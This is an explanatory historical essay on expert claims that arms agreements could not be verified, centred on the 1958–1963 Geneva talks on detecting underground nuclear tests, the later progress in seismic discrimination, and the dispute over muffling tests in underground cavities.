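# How expert claims that arms control could not be verified held up over time

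## What it means to say that an arms agreement cannot be verified

In arms control agreements, states agree to limit, reduce or give up particular weapons or military activities, such as nuclear tests, missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began to write provisions for checking compliance into these agreements in the late 1950s. Since about the same time, experts and officials have objected to one proposed agreement after another, usually by saying that it "cannot be verified", meaning that nobody could tell whether the other side was keeping it. The objection now also comes up over limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Baker (2023) warned in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that verification problems might make agreements infeasible even if states could settle on the rules.

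The claim that an arms agreement cannot be verified is sometimes a statement about what the available instruments can do. Speakers have also used it to express a guess about Soviet politics, a worry about factory secrets, or an unwillingness to accept any risk. Evidence that settles one of these does not settle the others.

### Monitoring and verification

Verification is the whole process of judging whether a party keeps an agreement, and monitoring is the part that collects data about the party's activities. If a satellite photographs a new shed at a missile base, that is monitoring. The rest of verification follows when analysts compare the picture with older ones and officials decide whether the treaty permits the shed. If they think it doesn't, they raise the matter with the other government. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a guide for the US Congress, calls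 the deciding stage "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because the data almost always leave some uncertainty and somebody has to judge whether it matters. In Washington, the State Department writes the formal verification assessment that goes to the Senate with a treaty, while the intelligence agencies are likely to send a separate monitoring assessment (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

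Whether an agreement can be verified also depends heavily on its wording. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 each but contained no agreed definition of which warheads to count. Woolf pointed out that neither side could confirm the other's figure, even with the data inspectors were still collecting under an earlier treaty.

Detection means noticing that an event took place, and identification means telling what kind of event it was. For example, a seismometer in Norway might detect a tremor in Kazakhstan, but seismologists would still have to identify it as an earthquake, a quarry blast or a nuclear test, which is usually harder. They express the size of an event as a seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of recorded ground waves on which one step up means waves ten times as large. For a nuclear explosion, they then try to work out the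 yield, its energy in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

The detection threshold is the smallest event that a monitoring system reliably detects. A network that detects every one-kiloton explosion but misses some half-kiloton ones has a threshold of about one kiloton. A false alarm is an innocent activity mistaken for a violation, as when analysts mistake an earthquake for a bomb. A government that makes accusations on thin evidence will catch more violators but also wrongly accuse more innocent parties. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, compared this problem to a speed trap. Where the limit is 55 miles an hour, police don't ticket a driver for a radar reading of 58.7, because speedometers and radar both err a little, but they don't hesitate to ticket one driving above 65.

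Violations are militarily significant when they are large or numerous enough to give the cheater a real advantage. If a nuclear power had declared a thousand missiles, hiding one more would hardly change the balance with another nuclear power, but hiding several hundred might.

One source of verification data is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods of watching another state, such as the American satellites that photographed Soviet missile silos. Treaties did not define the term. *Technology and politics*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gave the usual American explanation that the Soviet Union would not recognise US intelligence activities in third countries as legitimate, and the United States would not accept a definition that left them out.

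A declaration is a state's formal account of what it holds or does, which inspectors then check. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and international inspectors measure it. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where compliance is in question. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons let each side pick one of the other's deployed missiles at short notice and check how many warheads it carried. A challenge inspection is one that a party demands at short notice because it suspects another party of a violation, for example after seeing unexplained building work at an undeclared plant. According to Baker, early inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones.

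### Five claims behind one phrase

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, says that a successful verification system has to be feasible, effective and acceptable to all parties. An agreement can fail any of these tests, and people who called an agreement unverifiable have meant at least five different things.

An agreement may be called unverifiable because physical conditions would hide a violation. The best-known example is decoupling, which means setting off an underground explosion in a large cavity to muffle its ground waves. The decoupling factor is how many times weaker the waves are than those of an unmuffled explosion of equal yield. Soon after test-ban talks opened in 1958, American scientists calculated that the factor could reach 100 or more. Opponents of a ban in Washington seized on this as "conclusive proof", in the words of the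 National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, that a complete ban could not be verified. Measurement under real conditions can refute a claim like that. The claim also fails if the violation leaves some other trace, or if the concealment works only for violations too small to matter.

A claim that present instruments are too weak may be true for years and then stop being true. It rarely becomes true again, because, as SIPRI's *The politics of verification* put it, "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved". Such a claim can be tested by seeing how the instruments perform on events whose nature is already known. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment expected many of the disputes over hypothetical seismic networks to end once a real network had run in the Soviet Union for some time, because seismologists would then know how well waves travelled through the rock there and how much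 background noise the stations picked up.

People who say an agreement cannot be verified often have no complaint about the instruments but doubt that the other side will ever let them in. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, counted missile launchers but not warheads because, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, counting warheads required inspections that Moscow refused. Such a doubt is a forecast about a government, and only that government's conduct can refute it. Offers are weak evidence, since SIPRI documented that both superpowers sometimes proposed measures they knew the other would reject. A signed agreement is stronger evidence, and completed inspections are stronger still, provided that inspectors can enter the sites that matter.

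Another worry is that access would expose too many of one's own secrets. Soviet leaders said this often. In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew an offer of three inspections a year, claiming that the West would use them for espionage. Americans worried too. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would much like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. Negotiators need a procedure that shows whether a state is complying and reveals little else. If such a procedure exists and is used for years without a serious leak, that is evidence against the claim that verification would expose too much. Past disclosures are relevant too. Baker noted that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

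The last of the five is that even a rare missed violation would be intolerable. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable ban on all nuclear tests a contradiction. Every network has a detection threshold, so a total ban always covers some explosions too small to detect. Better instruments lower the threshold but cannot eliminate it, so they cannot refute the claim. Evidence can only test the premise that a single missed violation would matter.

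The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, considered how likely American intelligence was to detect new missiles and bombers. A new strategic weapon must go through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and Milburn and Watman thought that American intelligence had a fair to excellent chance of noticing every stage except research. Suppose the chance is only one in two at each of the other four. The chance that all four escape notice is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. This calculation treats the stages as independent, which probably overstates the chance of detection, since a state that has learned to hide its tests may well be good at hiding its factories. It is also of little use for agreements where people fear a single event or a small stock.

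Strict sceptics have a serious argument that a weak treaty can be worse than none. The Foreign Service Journal observed that a government that wrongly believes a threat has gone will probably not build other defences against it, and that a known blind spot may itself tempt someone to cheat. Whether the risk is worth taking is not a question for seismologists, and *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article in *Science* from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, left it to "political and military judgments".

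Claims that an agreement cannot be verified get mixed up with doubts about enforcement and with opposition to the agreement itself. Woolf recalled that many critics of the treaties of the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating. Better sensors would not resolve that concern about enforcement. Some people who call an agreement unverifiable also do not want it. SIPRI reported that, when the Reagan administration said a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be unverifiable, one analysis concluded that many of the officials involved opposed the idea of a ban. Such a motive does not make the claim false, though, and SIPRI also found genuine concerns about verification in the great majority of proposals.

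### Adequate, effective, nearly certain

In a paper on the START proposal, the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that experts avoid the word "verifiability" because it implies a capability that nobody can attain. They speak instead of adequacy, with levels of confidence from high to very low.

How much confidence verification must provide depends on what a party could gain by cheating and lose if caught. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to two parties who have each promised to stay on their own side of a river, which then freezes. Thinner ice represents better verification, deeper water a higher cost of getting caught, and the value of the far bank the gain from cheating. If the water is deep and the far bank holds nothing of value, even fairly thick ice will deter crossing, but if the water is shallow and the far bank holds a great prize, the ice has to be very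 thin.

During the 1970s the American standard was "adequate" verification, which meant high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and cancel out the advantage. Defense Secretary Harold Brown applied it in April 1979, after the United States had lost its monitoring stations in Iran. The New York Times reported his estimate that it would take about a year to regain enough of the lost capability "to verify adequately" the coming SALT II treaty on missiles and bombers. The standard could therefore be met without restoring all of that capability. Later that year the Carter White House declared the treaty "adequately verifiable" in a statement archived by The American Presidency Project. A British minister told Parliament that he had no reason to doubt the American judgement (Hansard, 1979).

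Reagan's officials found this standard too lax and asked for "effective" verification. They argued that the United States should also be able to detect violations of no military significance, because a country that lets another break treaties at will suffers politically. In practice the gap between the two standards narrowed. Paul Nitze, an adviser and negotiator for that administration, told senators in 1988 that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence". He was confident that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any period without a real prospect that Washington would get some sign of it. Woolf rightly remarked that this sounded much like the older standard.

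Near certainty is a stricter standard. John McCloy, a presidential adviser, came close to demanding it in 1961, just after Washington and Moscow had signed a joint statement of principles on disarmament. He told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that verification must also ensure that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". McCloy named no level of confidence, but taken literally, his requirement rules out even a small excess or a late discovery. Inspectors would also have to examine everything a country had kept, as well as what it had destroyed. The Soviet side refused to accept the requirement.

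Whether SALT II counted as verifiable depended on the standard applied. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) reported that, if Soviet practices did not change, the United States could monitor most limits on numbers with high or high-moderate confidence and most limits on the quality of weapons with high to moderate confidence. For some provisions, confidence was low. Under the test of adequacy, the low-confidence provisions are acceptable as long as cheating on them would bring no real advantage, and the White House drew on these findings when it called the treaty adequately verifiable. Under the stricter reading of "effective", the same provisions are a defect regardless of their military importance. If the standard is near certainty, even the provisions in the top category fail. The committee added in a footnote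 that its ratings described uncertainty in monitoring and did not measure military significance, so senators had to judge for themselves whether that uncertainty mattered militarily.

Standards for verification also change over time. In 1974 officials accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in estimates of Soviet test yields, but by the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a suspicion that the new figure was chosen because a newly proposed on-site method could meet it. Officials can also drop a standard entirely. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed verification measures in the Moscow Treaty because he thought neither side had any interest in evading it.

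### Judging a claim afterwards

An old claim that an agreement could not be verified can receive one of four verdicts. The claim held up if the obstacle was real and nobody found a way past it in the period the claim covered. It was overstated if it went beyond the evidence available at the time. It was overtaken if it was sound when made but better methods or wider access later removed the obstacle. It was untested if no agreement, inspection or experiment produced a result that could count for or against it.

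Whether a claim was "overstated" or "overtaken" depends on the period it covered. A seismologist who said in 1960 that existing stations could not tell small explosions from earthquakes might have been entirely right, even if a better network could do so in 1985. But that network would disprove a claim that no network ever could. The size of the violation also matters, since a claim may hold at one kiloton and fail at ten. One speech may contain several claims that deserve different verdicts. The same tests apply to optimists' promises that verification would work.

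Baker counted no known major failures in the strongest verification systems that states have widely used for nuclear treaties, and those systems caught the few serious attempts at violation that are known. But a violation that everybody missed would not appear in the count. The record is stronger evidence where an independent source, such as a defector, an opened archive or postwar inspectors, could later have exposed cheating. The outcome of a negotiation is much weaker evidence. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a number of inspections, but their disagreement does not show whether the inspections would have worked.

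## The Geneva talks on detecting underground nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

By early 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were both willing to discuss a halt to nuclear testing, but they disagreed on whether a control system should come before a signed agreement, as the United States wanted, or be discussed only afterward. To get around this, President Eisenhower proposed in April that scientists from the two sides meet to study how to detect violations. Khrushchev first objected that such talks would only cause delay, then accepted in May. His answer surprised officials in Washington. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the standard history of the negotiations, reports that nobody there had thought through what would follow if he said yes.

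The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with American, British, French and Canadian scientists on one side and Soviet, Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian scientists on the other. They had little trouble with detecting tests in the air or the sea, which produce sound, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test traps its debris, so distant instruments can detect only its ground waves, and earthquakes also produce them thousands of times a year.

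### One explosion in Nevada

The experts had only one underground nuclear explosion to learn from, a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier that the United States carried out in Nevada in September 1957. It was unclear how far away the test had been detected. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away had detected it. After scientists protested, the commission raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that the Alaskan record contains many other similar-sized signals from that day. A seismologist who did not already know when Rainier went off would have had trouble finding its signal.

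The Western scientists trusted only one test for telling explosions from earthquakes, the "first motion" of the P-wave, which is the fastest ground wave and arrives first. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. One clear downward first motion therefore rules out an explosion. The Western side wanted a readable first motion at five stations for every event. Because small explosions send out faint waves, this requirement largely determined how many stations the world would need.

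Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Western experts estimated that this network would identify 90 per cent of 20-kiloton explosions but only 5 per cent of one-kiloton ones. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. William Penney, the head of the British group, then proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. His system would correctly identify about 90 per cent of earthquakes that were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Between 20 and 100 such earthquakes a year would remain unidentified, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

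Both sides accepted Penney's plan. They concluded in their report that it was technically feasible to set up "a workable and effective control system", subject to stated "capabilities and limitations". The public mostly noticed the claim of feasibility. During the conference, James Fisk, the physicist who chaired the Western delegation, had tried to find out whether Washington considered the system's risks acceptable, but he never got an answer.

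Some Western participants came home with a better opinion of Soviet intentions. Herbert Scoville, who had served on the American panel that studied a test ban earlier that year, noted in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet side had pressed for a system sensitive down to one kiloton, which would have made little sense if it planned to cheat. It had also agreed to 15 to 20 control posts on its territory, each with a staff of 30 or more, some sampling flights with foreign observers aboard, and inspection in principle. Scoville concluded that Moscow would sooner renounce an agreement openly than risk being caught violating it.

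Formal treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. The day before, the United States had finished Hardtack II, a test series with eight underground explosions. Two of these, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), produced good seismic records, from which American seismologists drew two unwelcome conclusions. The seven stations used to calculate Rainier's magnitude had given unusually high readings, so the seismologists lowered their estimate for Rainier from 4.25 to 4.06. They also found that a first motion had to stand out from the background noise by a factor of three, rather than the two they had assumed.

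The correction of 0.19 mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so an explosion that produces weaker waves has to be distinguished from many more earthquakes. On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told the conference that the number of unidentified earthquakes at the five-kiloton level would be at least ten times higher than the experts had estimated. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, gave the Senate a figure of 700 to 3,000 a year. American officials now thought that the system would reach 90 per cent identification only at about 20 kilotons, so the technical basis for a treaty agreed less than five months earlier no longer held.

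The new estimate was hardly firmer than the old one. It was based on three explosions instead of one, but all three were in the same kind of rock at the same site. The stated margin of error on Rainier's magnitude, plus or minus 0.4, was twice the size of the correction. The scientists who finished the first analysis considered the change within experimental error. Jacobson and Stein add that some of the President's science advisers later felt they had approved it too hastily.

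### Two formulas and 22,000 earthquakes

For most of 1959 Soviet diplomats refused to discuss the Hardtack data. In November they gave way, and seismologists from the two sides, with a small British group, met in Geneva as Technical Working Group 2. The historian Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, worked through the verbatim records. The central quarrel concerned the relation between an explosion's yield and its seismic magnitude. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, each side fitted its own line:

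- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, that gap of 0.55 means ground waves about three and a half times as large under the Soviet formula. The gap narrows as yields rise. The formulas give 4.95 and 5.07 at 20 kilotons and agree at about 45 kilotons, so the two sides were mainly arguing about small tests.

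Both sides then estimated how many earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The experts of 1958 had put the worldwide figure at 10,000. The Americans now said 25,000, while the Soviet scientists said 7,400 at first and 3,000 in their final report. Seismologists' rule of thumb is that earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. By that rule, the gap of 0.55 between the two formulas multiplies the count by about 3.5, close to the ratio of 25,000 to 7,400. The formulas can therefore account for the first Soviet figure but not for the drop to 3,000, which presumably came from a lower estimate of how often small earthquakes happen.

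Nobody knew how often small earthquakes happened worldwide. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in 1960 that good counts existed only for California and New Zealand. He said that extrapolating from these to the whole world, let alone to the Soviet Union, involved uncertainties considerably larger than the entire change the Hardtack data had caused.

The formulas differed partly because the two sides used different measurements. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to discard readings from two southern California stations, Woody and Barrett, because they were much lower than the others. He also dropped every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, and the Soviet side left out data for the smaller explosions. For Blanca, the Soviet average was 5.1 and the American average was 4.8. Romney replied that the Americans used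 all the data. The mathematician John Tukey told the meeting that other statisticians would look "in a very peculiar way" at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure.

Riznichenko had a physical reason for some of the disputed exclusions. Stations at those distances lie in the shadow zone, where a layer of slower rock deep in the Earth spreads out and weakens the seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count this among the more substantive Soviet criticisms. But the exclusions also moved the result in the direction that suited Moscow, and Tukey was right to be suspicious of that.

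The two sides also disagreed about the Benioff seismograph, the American instrument that had recorded the Hardtack explosions. The Soviet scientists argued that the new data were irrelevant because the instrument distorted signals and did not match the one recommended in 1958. In the second week the delegates discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report differed, so each side could interpret the specification as describing its own type of instrument. The Americans then built a seismograph that followed the Soviet interpretation and set it up in Oklahoma next to one like those used for Hardtack. Within eight hours there was a small earthquake. The instrument built to the Soviet interpretation showed the first motion considerably less well, but the Soviet delegation did not change its position.

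By the end, according to Barth, each scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality". No Soviet scientist defended the Benioff and no American criticised it. The Americans took the same technical position despite their political differences. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, and Albert Latter, a declared opponent, together presented the theory of decoupling to an angry Soviet delegation. Barth found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and no instruction telling the Americans to play up the disagreement. Honest people could read the thin data either way, and the scientists on each side settled on the reading that fitted their government's position. Unanimity within a delegation was therefore poor evidence that the delegation was right. The British, who had less at stake, endorsed most of the American conclusions but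 not the ones on magnitude and the number of earthquakes.

### Twenty inspections, three, or none

Technical Working Group 2 broke up on 18 December 1959 with separate national reports. If instruments could not identify every event, inspectors would have to visit some of the unidentified ones, and the negotiators turned to how many. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit perhaps 30 per cent of the unidentified events above that threshold, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow accepted the threshold in March, on condition that nobody tested below it for the time being, but insisted that political leaders choose the number of inspections. By then, many of the Americans in the working group had also concluded that the number was a political matter.

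Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to discuss the issue at a summit in Paris, which collapsed in May 1960 after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In 1961 the Kennedy administration asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. At the end of August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. It tested openly, as Scoville had predicted, although no treaty banned the tests.

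American scientists had assumed that the Soviet Union had 60 to 100 unidentified seismic events a year above magnitude 4.75, but by 1962 new research had lowered their estimate to 10 to 15. If Washington had kept its formula of inspecting 30 per cent of unidentified events above the threshold, it would have needed three to five inspections a year, close to what Khrushchev had offered. But in 1962 it dropped the threshold and proposed to ban underground tests of every size. This added the smaller events, an estimated 50 to 75 a year, and three inspections would have covered only about one in twenty of those.

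After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two sides came closer. The Americans lowered their demand to eight to ten inspections and then to seven. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer but now renewed it at two or three, reportedly because he believed Washington would accept this. Moscow would also accept three sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", but Washington wanted at least seven. According to the National Academies, some participants saw five inspections as the logical compromise, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. The two governments also had not agreed on what an inspection team would be allowed to do.

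The number of inspections per year may not have deserved so much attention. Researchers from the Stanford Research Institute had studied inspection during Hardtack II and found that a team would have only a small chance of recovering radioactive debris from a deep test. The American delegation mentioned this in Geneva in 1959 but chose not to stress it. Inspections could still deter a violator, who could not be sure that the team would fail, but even seven a year would have produced much less proof than the bargaining implied.

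Richards and Zavales judge that a total ban would have lacked the votes in the Senate even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and said he was ready for a partial ban. When negotiators met in Moscow that month, the Americans brought the seismologist Frank Press, but Soviet officials told them that the Soviet seismologists were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Ten days later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on a text. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It required no inspections or control posts, because each party could watch for such tests with its own national technical means. The US Senate approved it by 80 to 19. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 tests underground.

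### How seismologists learned to tell the difference

The failure in Geneva led to funding for the science that had been missing there. In March 1959 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner advised Washington to spend heavily on seismology, a field that until then received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The resulting programme, Project Vela, increased that support more than thirtyfold. It paid for research explosions, seismometers in deep boreholes and the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network of about 125 stations, all recording in the same format. Before this, seismologists had mostly worked from paper records that rarely left the institution that owned them.

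First motion soon proved a poor way to tell explosions from earthquakes, because P-waves often grow so gradually out of the background noise that nobody can say whether the trace first went up or down. Seismologists had also hoped that explosions would produce no Love waves, which are surface waves that shake the ground from side to side. Then Nevada tests produced unmistakable Love waves, because an underground explosion can release strain already stored in the surrounding rock, much as a small earthquake does. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, say this surprise did much to thwart Kennedy's attempt at a total ban, since seismologists could no longer guarantee that they could tell explosions from earthquakes.

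The method that worked compares two magnitudes of the same event. Seismologists measure one from body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior with a period of about one second, and the other from surface waves, which travel along the crust with a period of about 20 seconds. An explosion is brief and starts from a small volume of rock, while an earthquake breaks a longer stretch of fault more slowly and puts more of its energy into surface waves. An earthquake therefore normally has a larger surface-wave magnitude than an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude. Among events in Nevada, the average difference was 0.8 of a magnitude, which means the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times as large.

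Seismologists at Columbia University and elsewhere published the first measurements of this in 1963, too late to influence that year's treaty. With the new network, they could apply the comparison worldwide to events of magnitude 4.5 and above.

Seismologists can identify more than 90 per cent of the world's earthquakes because they occur either too deep to be explosions or under the sea. No one drills deep enough to set off a bomb 30 kilometres down, so any event at that depth is an earthquake. An explosion under the sea sends an unmistakable sound through the water, so its absence marks an offshore event as an earthquake. Sykes and Evernden calculated that only about half a per cent of earthquakes take place at shallow depth on or near Soviet land. At that rate, the American estimate in 1959 of 25,000 earthquakes a year would include about 125 such events, and the Soviet estimate of 3,000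 would include 15.

Researchers tested three ways of telling earthquakes from explosions (depth, location and a comparison of magnitudes) on all 948 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more recorded over 162 days in 1972. Together, the three methods identified every one. The same year, the United States gave a United Nations committee a list of 25 earthquakes that supposedly looked like explosions. When Sykes and two colleagues re-examined them, about half turned out to be ordinary earthquakes whose original magnitudes mostly came from only one or two stations. Only one cluster, in Tibet, still could not be classified from its magnitudes, but some stations had recorded a downward first motion there, which ruled out explosions.

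Sykes and Evernden, who openly favoured a total ban, concluded that seismic networks could police one down to about one kiloton. The 1972 trial supports them only down to magnitude 4.5. The one-kiloton figure depended on a network of 15 to 30 stations that had been proposed but not built in 1982, though later networks could detect even smaller explosions. They also thought the world might have had a total ban in 1963 if seismologists had "done their homework". That is harder to believe, given the opposition in Congress and Khrushchev's retreat on inspections.

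### Who was closer in 1959

The two formulas can be checked against later measurements. The last two columns use relations that seismologists published in 1981 for a common type of rock at the Nevada test site and in 1992 for the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan.

| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada, later relation | Kazakhstan, later relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
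| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

In Nevada, where all the data came from, the actual magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion was almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet estimates, and at higher yields the American formula was more accurate. But the goal was to monitor the Soviet Union, where explosions produce stronger seismic waves because the rock around them and along the path transmits energy better. Even the Soviet formula underestimated magnitudes there. The magnitude limit of 4.75 that Moscow accepted in 1960 would have allowed tests of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 kilotons in Kazakhstan.

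There was a hint of this in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported seismic waves as strong as those of a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter refused to believe the report without more details. Richards and Zavales would now expect waves of that strength.

The Soviet side was also closer on the number of earthquakes. Romney thought that 20,000 a year reached magnitude 4, but the later count is about 7,500. Using the rule of thumb and the last two columns of the table, that later count implies roughly 9,000 earthquakes a year as strong as a one-kiloton test in Nevada and 2,700 as strong as one in Kazakhstan. The 1958 experts' estimate of 10,000 and the Soviet estimate of 3,000 are each close to one of these figures, while the American estimate of 25,000 is well above both. Romney had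 also expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could tell from five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s the number was about zero.

The Soviet scientists were partly lucky, though, because they had not yet recorded a nuclear explosion in their own rock and had reached their low figure by discarding inconvenient readings from Nevada. The Americans were right about the Benioff seismograph, and right that nobody in 1959 had a proven way to identify small events. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton test called Gnome in New Mexico. Calculations from the seismic data gave a depth of about 130 kilometres, so the test would have been classed as an earthquake under inspection rules that Moscow had proposed.

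The American claim that known methods could not reliably tell small tests from earthquakes was sound when made but out of date within a decade, and its numbers were overstated. The Soviet assurance that the problem was already solved was also overstated, though its figures have held up better. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even without Penney's network, which was never built. They estimate that with the network, monitoring would have reached down to about magnitude 3, ten times better than Washington had asked for.

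## The claim that tests could be muffled in underground cavities

Explosions can be distinguished from earthquakes only when their seismic waves are strong enough to measure. Early in 1959, while Soviet diplomats in Geneva were refusing to discuss the Hardtack data, American physicists proposed that a country could cheat by setting off a nuclear test in a large underground cavity, which would make its waves much weaker. This was a more serious threat to a test ban than the dispute over earthquakes, because better instruments could reduce the number of unidentified earthquakes, but a large test might never be detected if the muffling was strong enough.

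### How a cavity weakens the waves

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb is tightly surrounded by rock. The explosion vaporises, melts and crushes this rock and pushes it outward, producing strong ground waves, though they carry only a few per cent of the energy. If the bomb goes off inside a large cavity, most of the energy heats the gas there and raises its pressure, which spreads over the whole wall. If the pressure is low enough, the rock gives a little and springs back without breaking, and seismologists call the explosion fully decoupled. It still produces some waves, and a larger cavity would not weaken them further. In a cavity too small for the bomb, the wall deforms permanently and the muffling is only partial.

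A bigger bomb needs a bigger cavity, so the decoupling factor alone does not show how large a bomb anyone could muffle or whether they could prepare the test in secret. Politicians and some experts later quoted the factor as if it did.

### Three hundred to one, then two thousand

The idea came from Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory and a leading opponent of a test ban. Teller complained that the Geneva experts of 1958 had not discussed deliberate evasion. He wrote, in a passage that Richards and Zavales quote, that "the bootlegger has a great advantage" in a contest with the police. Albert Latter and three colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, developed the theory and published it in a 1959 report. They calculated that a cavity could weaken seismic waves by a factor of up to 300. If waves grow in proportion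 to yield, a muffled 300-kiloton bomb would produce waves like those of an unmuffled one-kiloton bomb. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons, so a state could in theory have hidden a bomb more than twenty times as powerful.

Nobody had yet tried this with a nuclear explosion. Lloyd Berkner's panel, which advised Washington that March to spend heavily on seismology, also looked at the theory and thought a cavity could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. Within a few months, government advisers had estimates that differed by a factor of thirty.

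Hans Bethe defended the theory alongside Latter in Geneva in late 1959, even though he wanted a test ban. He recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned", because the theory implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviet side had asked why a country that seriously wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to evade it. After several meetings, the Soviet scientists conceded that the theory was valid but said there was no proof that it would work in practice. British delegates reported on a few small TNT explosions in cavities that seemed to support it. The talks ended without a recommendation on how to counter muffling.

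Sykes (2000) reports in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* that Teller and Latter told Congress in 1960 that a further refinement could raise the muffling factor to 2,000. A two-megaton bomb would then look like a one-kiloton bomb. Very small nuclear explosions in Nevada later showed that the refinement did not provide the extra muffling.

At the same hearings Teller said he had a hunch that progress would favour concealment over detection. Bethe replied that the next gains would be in detection. Neither man could prove his forecast, but Teller's was the riskier basis for policy. Seismology had received very little funding before 1959, so it had a lot of room to improve, while the theory of decoupling already assumed a nearly ideal cavity.

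### Cowboy, Sterling and a Soviet test

The first substantial experiment was Project Cowboy, a series of chemical explosions that the United States carried out in the winter of 1959 to 1960. Scientists set off some charges in cavities and others in close contact with the rock to compare the seismic waves. Cowboy confirmed that cavities muffle explosions, but Richards and Zavales report that it indicated a muffling factor below 300.

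Latter interpreted the results differently. In RAND's March 1960 memorandum *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, he maintained that 300 was "still the best estimate". He also argued that muffling weakens only gradually when a cavity is too small, so even a 20-kiloton test in an undersized cavity might escape detection by the network proposed at Geneva.

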